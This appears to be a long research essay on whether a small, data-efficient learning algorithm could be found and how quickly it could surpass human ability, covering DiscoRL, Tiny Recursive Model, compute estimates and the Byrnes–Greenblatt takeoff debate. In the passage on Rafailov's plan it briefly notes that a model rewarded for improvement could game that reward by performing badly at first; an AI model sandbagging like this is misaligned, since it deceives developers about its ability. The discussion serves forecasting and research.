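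Reinforcement learning has achieved a much larger reduction in data. MuZero used 20 billion frames to learn each Atari game. EfficientZero V2, a descendant that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, used 400,000, or about two hours of play. On a smaller set of games, its median score was 129% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. Like MuZero, it plans with a learned model, but it also repeatedly reprocesses old experience with its improved network, so it does more computation for each frame. It still struggles in games where rewards are rare. Its results are some of the best evidence that a network with random weights can learn quickly, but an Atari game is tiny compared with the world a child has to understand.

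### A seven-million-parameter puzzle solver

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), is a more extreme attempt to get strong results from a small model and little data. It has about 7 million parameters and no pretraining on text. It attempts ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The network drafts an answer and then revises it repeatedly, using the same two layers each time. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than many language models of the time.

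Much of the score comes from how the researchers train and test the network. They expand each puzzle into as many as 1,000 variants by recolouring, rotating or reflecting the grids. In this way they teach the network which changes leave a rule intact, much as AlphaGo Zero's designers did for Go. At test time, they run the network on many variants of a puzzle and choose the final answer by vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues, who analysed a trained copy later in 2025, found that voting added about 11 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and that the first round of revision achieved most of the final accuracy.

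When the researchers replaced the label that identifies each puzzle with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. The network trains on the puzzles' example pairs beforehand, including those from the test puzzles, and doesn't see them when it answers. Instead, it uses the label to select which learned rule to apply. Unlike a person, it therefore needs more training to work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle.

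The Tiny Recursive Model still learned from very few original puzzles, so a small network with the right inductive bias can be very data-efficient in a narrow field. But large models have since overtaken it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which learned from an enormous amount of data, scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, far above the Tiny Recursive Model's score. François Chollet designed the benchmark's puzzles to test how well a solver learns from a few examples.

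### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

The GPT-6 Astra result supports the main objection to Patel's ratio. As Zador argued, training a network has to accomplish what evolution and individual learning do together. A teenager learning to drive already has 16 years of experience with objects, speed and other people. A fairer comparison would have an educated adult and a pretrained model each learn something new.

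Pretrained models can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in the prompt, or use a new programming library after reading its documentation once. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Another reader of Patel's essay suggests that models may need less data than people to learn a new language this way. The same reader points out that nobody could match a language model at predicting the next token, so anyone who compares the two by loss is crediting people with a skill they don't have.

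People also become much slower when their previous knowledge stops helping. In 2018 Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies and other objects by sight. Players finished the original in under two minutes but took more than 20 on the altered version, which they explored almost at random. The experiment shows that much of a person's speed on a new task comes from what they already know, though it doesn't separate inherited knowledge from knowledge learned since birth.

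Sutskever partly agrees with the objection. He told Patel that pretraining is meant to serve as both evolution and a person's early years, but that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of the data understands what he knows more deeply than models do and doesn't make some of their mistakes. Patel thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning, because the genome is too small to hold everything a brain learns, and that the brain still had to acquire most of its content within a lifetime.

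Patel's best reply is that models still need far more teaching and practice than people do after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts for each new skill they want a model to have. The experts write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. One data company even advertised for specialists in turning old documents into polished Word files. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, whereas a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. If pretraining had fully made up for evolution and childhood, models should need little teaching or practice to learn these later skills.

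Companies might reply that they are paying for reliability across millions of users, which a few examples in a prompt can't provide. If so, in-context learning doesn't replace training. What a model learns from its prompt is also lost when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again. A student who learns algebra can use it to learn calculus the next year and physics after that, but a model with frozen weights would need notes on algebra and calculus in its prompt for every physics lesson. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that come from long practice. To make such a skill permanent, developers have to retrain the model, using the same method that needs so much data.

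The ability to learn in context also has to be acquired through training. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test BabyLM models by prompting them, but found that models trained on so little data couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. AdA learned to adapt quickly without any text, but it needed years of simulated experience. In both cases, a slow learning process produced the quick learner. If we count pretraining as a substitute for evolution, we should also count the pretrained weights as part of the quick learner's starting system, which is then no longer small.

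The objection undermines the ratio of 50,000 or more as a measure of how bad current algorithms are, because the ratio compares learners that start in very different conditions. The objection does less to explain why later skills take so much data to learn. A more informative experiment would give an educated adult and a pretrained model the same materials on an unfamiliar subject, take the materials away, and test how well each could use what it had learned to master the next subject.

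### Where inefficiency is affordable

A learner can be useful without being efficient. Patel points out that a person who had to read every public program on the internet before he could write one would never be worth training. A model can do that reading once and use what it learned in billions of conversations. Companies can collect or create enough examples to train models on common office tasks, and their revenue suggests that the effort is worthwhile.

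A critic whom Patel addresses as Nathan thinks the field should build on such strengths instead of trying to copy human learning. Nathan accepts that the brain proves efficient learning is possible, but he thinks reproducing it might take an enormous amount of research, while current methods are already transforming what AI can do. Patel agrees that companies should keep scaling. But he thinks that if models can do this much without learning efficiently, models that could also learn like people would be far more powerful. They would still work faster than people, read vastly more and coordinate better with one another.

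A data-efficient learner would have the greatest advantage in work that offers few examples, such as a new field of science, a rare disease or the habits of a single company. Patel notes that some jobs involve such problems every day. A company can't hire hundreds of experts in a subject that nobody yet understands.

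## How the learning algorithm could be found

Nobody has built a system that starts small and then learns any subject as efficiently as a person does. The fourth premise of the case for a small learner is that someone, or some AI, can find the algorithm for one before incremental scaling reaches superintelligence. We can think of this as a search through possible learning algorithms. The search is hard if there are many candidates, if each takes a lot of computing power to test, or if the right one doesn't stand out in tests that use little computing power. People could find the algorithm by having a good idea, or leave the search to an optimisation program, a simulation of evolution or AI research agents.

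### Ideas tested on modest hardware

Sutskever is relying on people to find the learning algorithm. He told Patel that researchers don't need the largest computers to prove a new idea. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that he helped build and that began the current boom in neural networks, needed only two graphics processors. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64, and he thinks those were equivalent to about two of today's. He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them convincingly. In his view, computers are now large enough, but scaling worked so well that everyone started doing the same thing, and there are more companies than ideas.

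Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would recognise the next transformer among 50 ideas when it had raised $3 billion and OpenAI reportedly spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that his competitors divide their computing power among many products and projects, and that his company has enough to show whether its approach is correct.

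Patel's objection has experimental support. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced in language modelling. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate that the transformer's advantage grows to several hundredfold at the scale of 2023's models. A small test would therefore have shown that the transformer was better, but not how large its advantage would become. Some algorithms might even do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the most useful innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, work best at scale.

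### A learning rule that a machine found

Every reinforcement learning program needs an update rule, which turns experience into changes to the network's weights. People usually write this rule themselves. For example, the rule they wrote for DQN, a well-known method for learning Atari games, trains a network to predict the next reward plus the network's own estimate of the rewards after that. In *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Silver used a computer to learn the rule instead.

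Their rule is itself a neural network, called the meta-network, which Gaspard (2026) compares to a teacher in *GREMLIN*. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its teaching is useless. The researchers create a large population of agents and give each one a game to play. An agent's network outputs a probability for each possible action and a list of other numbers with no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces targets for all of these outputs. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets, then continues playing.

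A slower process improves the meta-network. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform after these adjustments, then work backwards through the adjustments to calculate how a small change in each of the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' rewards. They use the result, called a meta-gradient, to update the meta-network. After many repetitions, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents that start with random weights.

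Leaving some numbers without a preset meaning lets the search discover new things for an agent to predict. Oh and colleagues found that these numbers came to carry information about large rewards in the near future and about how varied the agent's later choices would be, although nobody had specified that either would be useful.

The team trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of games outside its training set, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon exploration game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the best existing methods across their benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with different kinds of observations and many more parameters,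 and they improved when the researchers added more games and more varied ones.

According to Gaspard, discovering Disco103 took 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips 60 hours. Gaspard also compared it with DQN on six games. Disco103 won two of them, Qbert and Seaquest:

| Game (higher is better) | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
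| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The comparison shows that Disco103 isn't the best rule in every setting. It doesn't contradict DeepMind's results, because its agents were much smaller than DeepMind's, learned from short lists of numbers instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps instead of 200 million.

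*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with other small tasks. Disco103 scored higher than DQN on one task that never resets (0.94 to 0.77) and lower on another (0.73 to 0.96). Disco103 seemed to adapt faster than DQN when Luo reversed the effect of the controls in a simple game, but the advantage disappeared once both methods stored the same amount of past experience.

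To test whether people even have to supply the games, Gaspard trained his own meta-network on 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with the untrained one on all 26 games he tried, including the six in the table, but they did worse than DQN on all six. He ran the search only once and with much less training than DeepMind used, so it is too early to know whether random games could produce a competitive rule.

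DiscoRL is the best evidence that a computer can find a learning rule that competes with human designs. But people chose the agents' architecture, the games and the method for improving the teacher. The search also depended on testing candidate rules many times. To find an algorithm that learns physics or medicine as a person does, researchers would need a way to score candidates on that kind of learning, and each test could take a great deal of compute.

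### Repeating evolution

In 2019 the AI researcher Jeff Clune proposed automating nearly all of the search with what he called AI-generating algorithms. He thought it might be too hard for people to invent all the parts of a general intelligence and fit them together. He suggested searching for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments all at once, and pointed to evolution as proof that a simple process can eventually produce general intelligence. DiscoRL automates the search for a learning algorithm, and XLand's task generator is a step towards automating the search for environments.

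In one experiment by Clune and colleagues, a program called POET generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and moved successful walkers from one course to another. Some walkers mastered difficult courses that the same optimisation method couldn't solve when it trained walkers on those courses directly. Skills learned on one course helped walkers master others, which is a reason to search for environments and learners together.

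In her 2020 draft report on AI forecasting, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to repeat evolution in full by adding up the computation that our ancestors' nervous systems performed. Most of that computation came from tiny worm-like animals. If about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time and each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, they would perform somewhat more than 10⁴¹ FLOP in a billion years. A hundred million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need about 32 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. A search that was a billion times more efficient would still take the same chips about 32 years.

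The total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, but engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. The only feedback in natural selection is which animals leave more offspring, whereas a meta-gradient shows how to improve every weight in the teacher at once. Engineers can also begin with neural networks that already learn well. Nobody knows how many factors of ten these advantages would save, so Cotra's figure is more useful as a warning about blind search than as an estimate of the computation a well-designed search would need.

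### Training a model to learn

Rafael Rafailov, a researcher at Thinking Machines Lab, wants a learning algorithm to emerge inside a large model, according to VentureBeat's report on his talk in San Francisco. He said current models don't keep what they learned the day before. Training has the same flaw, because a model that solves a hard mathematics problem receives a reward but doesn't keep any useful ideas it developed along the way.

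Rafailov would give the model a graduate textbook and have it work through the chapters and exercises in order. Developers would reward its progress instead of the number of problems it solved, so the model would benefit from developing ideas that help with later chapters. He believes a general learning algorithm could emerge with enough compute and a wide enough range of subjects. He thinks most of the necessary architecture already exists, but that the right data and objectives are missing.

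AdA provides some support for this, since slow training on many tasks produced an agent that could adapt quickly to new ones. Rafailov acknowledges that such methods have worked only at small scale and that his plan would need many breakthroughs in memory, engineering, data and optimisation. Progress is also difficult to measure. A model rewarded for improvement could increase its reward by doing badly at the start, so developers would need a test it couldn't manipulate this way.

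Sutskever and Rafailov both want a superhuman learner, but Rafailov's version would probably emerge from a large pretrained model. Its learning algorithm might then be impossible to separate from everything else the model has learned. DiscoRL's rule is easier to reuse because the meta-network is separate from the agents and can train a new one from scratch. The success of Rafailov's plan would produce a very efficient learner, but it wouldn't show that such a learner can start small.

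### AI systems as researchers

AI agents are already searching for learning algorithms. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), an evolutionary search uses language models to propose update rules, which determine how an agent learns from its experience. The agent's network and the optimiser that adjusts its weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the rule. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a new variant of an established method for games with hidden information. The variant outperformed the best existing methods.

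Both projects searched for a better version of one part of a method that people had already invented. They show that AI can help with the search, but neither produced a new paradigm. AI companies' figures for how much of their code or research their models carry out don't settle whether AI could produce one, because a model could do most of a laboratory's work without having any new ideas about how learning should happen.

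In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will help researchers find the new algorithm the way Google and PyTorch already do. That may underestimate agents that can propose and test thousands of candidates. But such agents are most useful when a quick test shows which candidate is better, and a new paradigm might at first do worse than a language model that engineers have spent years improving. If good ideas outperform others only at scale, agents will have to wait for large experiments, as people do. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that this dependence on scale could support arguments for or against an explosion of progress in AI software, depending on other assumptions.

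### Is there one thing to find?

All these searches are more promising if a few big discoveries are enough. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into the architecture of a mind could make an enormous difference. He pointed, as Byrnes later did, to how little evolution separates people from other apes. A team with the right insights might therefore build an AI that quickly surpassed everyone else.

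Hanson thought that a mind's ability depends mainly on having a lot of good content, and that most progress comes from many small innovations. He admired Cyc, a project in which people had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. He dismissed the hope that someone could reach human-level intelligence just by feeding raw data into the right architecture. In his view, the ability to accumulate culture separated people from other apes, and that gain could happen only once. He expected many companies to advance together because they can copy or buy each other's innovations.

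They returned to the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and DeepMind improved its program while discarding all of that knowledge. The new program was also simpler than its predecessors and didn't need a collection of specialised parts from different companies. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's rapid progress, and said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

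Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks. A short program can sort a list much faster than any person, and linear regression makes better predictions from a table of numbers than people do. Architecture matters a great deal in such tools. But most useful software combines many tools with a lot of complicated detail, and he expected general intelligence to do the same. He considered AlphaGo Zero a valuable new tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed.

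Hanson's caution is reasonable, because few subjects are like Go, where a program can generate all the content it needs by playing. Language models have since provided a broader test, and the results partly support both men. A fairly simple architecture trained on raw text has achieved far more than Cyc, which counts against what Hanson said in 2008. But that text contains centuries of accumulated human knowledge, so the success also depends on the kind of content he thought was essential.

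### Where language models' gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. Most of the changes they tested, such as better ways to represent a word's position, reduced the compute needed by less than half.

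The researchers could account for a gain of about 3,360 times. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. The Chinchilla study's correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the first two account for 88% of the gain. They conclude that progress came in rare jumps, with long periods of small refinements between them.

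Both big changes save more compute as training runs grow. If developers had adopted the transformer and then only bought more chips for larger training runs, its measured advantage over an LSTM would have kept growing. Part of what looked like steady algorithmic progress may therefore have been the growing benefit of one discovery. This fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture better than Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights.

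However, the largest networks in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 is an extrapolation to training runs about a million times larger. A small error in how fast the advantage grows would change that factor considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in models with improvements in data since GPT-2 and found that data contributed more. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was therefore much less important, but their result is closer to Hanson's emphasis on content.

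Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the work of Gundlach and colleagues to support his position. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, adjustments to suit the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these factors as a plausible breakdown of the 600 and didn't measure each one.

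Byrnes infers that once researchers have the right basic idea, they soon get close to the best performance it allows. If so, finding a small learner mainly requires finding one idea. He stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models and that the analogy is weak evidence.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures much faster progress in reducing the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability. Its central expectation for the next year is a 20-fold reduction, with a range from 2 to 200. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that Byrnes leaves out reinforcement learning from human ratings and from answers that a computer can check. These methods let a small model match a larger one that lacks them, so the commenter thinks they should count as efficiency gains. Counting them adds important inventions after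 the transformer, which weakens Byrnes's argument from a single big idea.

### Why hasn't anyone found it already?

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much potential for profit. But he gives examples of inventions that people could have made years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat that became famous in 2025. Nuclear chain reactions are arguably another. He also mentions the study of cause and effect in statistics, which was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

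These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but not that this is likely when thousands of well-paid experts are looking. No industry was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, as companies now are to improve AI. Byrnes could answer with Sutskever's remark that nearly all the companies are doing the same thing. If so, far fewer people are looking for an alternative than the amount of money in AI suggests.

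Critics of Byrnes make a better argument when they accept that the algorithm may still be undiscovered but expect researchers to find a crude, inefficient version first. Companies would run that version on large clusters or combine it with language models, and it would be useful well before anyone found the efficient one. Evolution seems to support this, because it works in small steps, and each major part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful before the next one appeared. But engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. A copy of a steam engine may do nothing until the last part is in place, even though earlier, cruder engines worked.

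Patel's point about testing at scale could explain why a good idea has gone unnoticed, but Byrnes can't easily use that explanation. He thinks the algorithm could train on a single gaming graphics card, and he expects progress toward it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their code. By his estimate, those researchers have had enough computing power for years, so he has to argue that the idea is very hard to think of.

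## How fast such a system could pass human ability, and on how much compute

Byrnes thinks the right algorithm is very hard to find. Once someone has it, he expects it to need little compute for training and little further research to become superintelligent. Either prediction could be right without the other, since the amount of compute a learner needs may not determine how fast it improves.

### The compute in a human lifetime

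We can estimate how much compute a small learner needs from how much a brain performs while a person grows up. In a widely used 2020 estimate of the brain's speed, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each pass on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match what the brain can do.

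Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. Byrnes argues for 10¹⁴ FLOP per second or less in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which lowers the total to 10²³ or less. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times the higher lifetime figure and at least 200 times the lower one.

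Other people expect much higher compute requirements. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. Over 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters assumed no important improvements in algorithms, or had in mind a less capable system that reaches the required level by brute force.

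The lifetime figure leaves out the compute that evolution used, which Cotra put at more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. It also holds only if the machine learns as much from each hour of experience as a person does, a data efficiency that nobody has yet achieved. A learner that needed 100 times as much experience would use 100 times the compute, or 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is between half and five times what GPT-4's training took.

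Brains and language models also differ in how they divide compute between learning and working. Raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as the engineer's next year of work. Byrnes reports that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has suggested that the ratio for AI is several hundred million. Carl Shulman explains the difference by arguing that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years, but that people die long before then. If he is right, a machine with a brain's capacity could keep improving long after it had used a lifetime's worth of compute. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation, but doubts that it is most of it.

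### Training on one gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes goes further and guesses that a human-level system could train from random starting weights on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that trained language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the lower lifetime figure.

He gives his reasons in the 2023 essay, which is mainly about running such a system and covers training only briefly. He keeps Carlsmith's method but thinks that the brain has closer to 10¹⁴ synapses, that 0.1 signals per second is the better guess, and that one FLOP per signal is enough. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He is also comfortable dividing this by perhaps another 100, because a program that runs the brain's algorithm directly should need much less compute than one that simulates neurons. He admits that he doesn't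 justify this number.

He does offer analogies. A laptop takes vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. A near-perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo needed a PC with a clock about 1,000 times faster than the console's, while cruder imitations played the same games on ordinary PCs in the 1990s. These examples show that faithful simulation can be very wasteful, but they are weaker support for a further factor of 100, because an estimate of one FLOP per signal already leaves out nearly all of a neuron's biology.

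The training claim depends on roughly that factor. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the gaming card Byrnes uses as an example, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. If the brain's algorithm takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the card runs slightly slower than a brain and would need 24 years to go through 20 years of experience. If the algorithm takes only 10¹², the card would need about three months. Byrnes writes that training on one card might take "many months", but a training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would take about 7.6 years.

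He actually expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish in perhaps a couple of weeks. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at low precision, so ten running at full speed would perform 2 × 10²² FLOP in 23 days. This claim is more consistent than the one about a single gaming card, and it still implies that a university department could do the training.

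Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which is what a person would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. The card can read that much from its memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The new limit is more than the 16 gigabytes of memory in his original argument, but he kept his overall conclusion. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

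A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* adds that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. Signals in the brain are sparse, since few synapses are active at any moment. A card simulating them would waste much of its time multiplying by zero or fetching scattered numbers from memory. A different algorithm might suit the hardware better, but the count of synaptic signals would then be a less direct guide to how much compute it would need.

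Byrnes gives a 75% probability that, about three years after the method becomes widely known, one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level system at human speed. He allows those years for engineers to make the method efficient. His biggest doubt is that researchers might miss a principle that cuts the brain's computation by many factors of ten, and use enormous computers to make up for it. The first such systems would then appear in large data centres, as his critics expect.

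### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes expects the system to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent in 0 to 2 years, with 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models develop into superintelligence, involves millions of person-years of research over the same gap. That is too much for human researchers alone, so AI systems have to do most of the work in that scenario.

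Byrnes's estimate depends on when he starts counting. A system becomes relevant, in his sense, when it helps with AI research, opens large new markets or persuades many people that it will soon lead to human-level AI. Language models reached that stage early because they learn to reproduce what people write. A learner that can't copy human answers has to build its own understanding, including of language, before it can do any useful intellectual work. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it on the way to superintelligence would already have stopped it before then.

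Language models also make it harder for a new method to attract attention, because it will seem unimpressive until it can do something they can't. As they improve, the new method has to get further before people notice it, leaving less progress to make before superintelligence. This makes a short final stretch more plausible, but the 30 person-years could still follow decades of obscure work. At the lower end of Byrnes's range, a single training run passes both points within about a week.

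The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a formula that helps to separate this view from the usual story of self-improvement:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In *AI 2027*, as Byrnes reads it, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI researchers make optimization power rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once people have the right algorithm, so a small team working at a constant rate would be enough for fast progress.

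We can't tell from the formula which description is right. If each improvement makes the next one ten times harder to find, fifteen researchers will soon be stuck, whatever algorithm they started with. Byrnes expects low recalcitrance because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, but his critics dispute that a simple core would make the remaining work quick.

### Weaker versions on bigger computers

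Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a new paradigm might exist, and that machines would have many ways to improve on people. But he expects someone to build an inefficient version of the new learner long before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks that more than a year before that point, someone will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that can do big parts of AI research.

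Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core means quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet developing them took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is considerably more complicated than a language model, so there may be more to get right.

He then proposes combining the new learner with imitation. People don't learn from others the way models do in pretraining, but developers could modify a brain-like algorithm and train it on the best human data with 10²⁶ FLOP. An early version would then be useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and its progress would be continuous with that of existing models. Imitation gave this kind of head start in Go, where the network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games was stronger than AlphaGo Zero early in training.

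Byrnes answered that forcing people to repeat whatever they hear would interfere with their understanding. He also expects any system that relies on imitation to be no better than a language model, in which case it hasn't yet reached the point from which he starts counting. Greenblatt responded that language models apply what they learn from random public code to many other tasks, and that people learn this way too, though from far less data. His argument requires only that developers can make some use of human data, which seems likely given how much they have and how long they have practised using it.

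Greenblatt also answers Byrnes's challenge to critics to name a bottleneck. The first version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top human experts, though it would already beat people at a number of specific tasks. That would be 10²⁶ FLOP by the lower lifetime figure. Researchers would then have to close the thousandfold gap in efficiency or wait for more chips.

Byrnes answers this kind of objection by pointing to the some 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have published on the details of the brain. He thinks that once researchers understand the broad outline, they can quickly look up any trick they are missing. Greenblatt finds this possible but unlikely, especially before AI can do AI research itself. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured also suggest that researchers might need big clusters to develop a better method.

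Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the most extreme scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there is a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He calls these views unsettled and says he might go a little above 3% out of deference to people who disagree.

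### From skilled human to superhuman

AlphaZero is Byrnes's main analogy for rapid progress past human level, so Greenblatt tried to estimate how much more compute such progress takes. He measures ability in standard deviations (SD) above the median person in a field. If ability follows a bell curve in a profession of two million people, someone 2 SD above the median ranks about 50,000th, 4 SD ranks 63rd, and 5 SD is just above the best person in the field.

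Greenblatt places a skilled Go player at 2 SD and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5 SD, which is about 3 SD above the best human player. The program therefore has to gain 5.5 SD. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s SD, the required increase is

$$10^{5.5/s}$$

He estimates that AlphaZero gains 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute and concludes that the climb takes roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI at the level of top experts, however, he expects a gain of about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. The climb would then take about 38,000 times more compute, because the gain per tenfold increase is in the exponent.

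Greenblatt explains the lower figure in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* GPT-4 scored about 1 SD higher than GPT-3.5 on exams taken by people, including 1.2 SD on a law school test and 0.5 SD on a college entrance exam. He thinks this took 10 to 30 times more effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Three successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each gained about 1 SD in competitive programming and mathematics, also with roughly tenfold increases in effective compute. He stresses that the error bars are huge. The 1.2 SD gain he estimates also comes with three times as many copies and a 25% increase in speed, so a developer focused only on ability could gain more.

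Data on human brain size suggest much higher returns. People whose brains are 12% (1 SD) larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SD higher on average. A tenfold increase is about 20 steps of 12%, so extending the trend that far gives a gain of 6 SD. Greenblatt doesn't give this estimate much weight, because it extrapolates far from a small correlation and because healthier genes may produce both a larger brain and a better one. But Byrnes expects a brain-like learner, for which brain size could be a better guide than language models' exam scores.

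The table applies the formula to these estimates. The last column assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold per year, which is Greenblatt's figure for the current pace.

| Basis of the estimate | SD per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 5.5 SD | Time at 15-fold per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and IQ, highest | 6 | 8 times | 9 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, higher | 4 | 24 times | 14 months |
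| AlphaGo Zero, lower | 2 | 560 times | 2.3 years |
| Greenblatt's best guess for AI | 1.2 | 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

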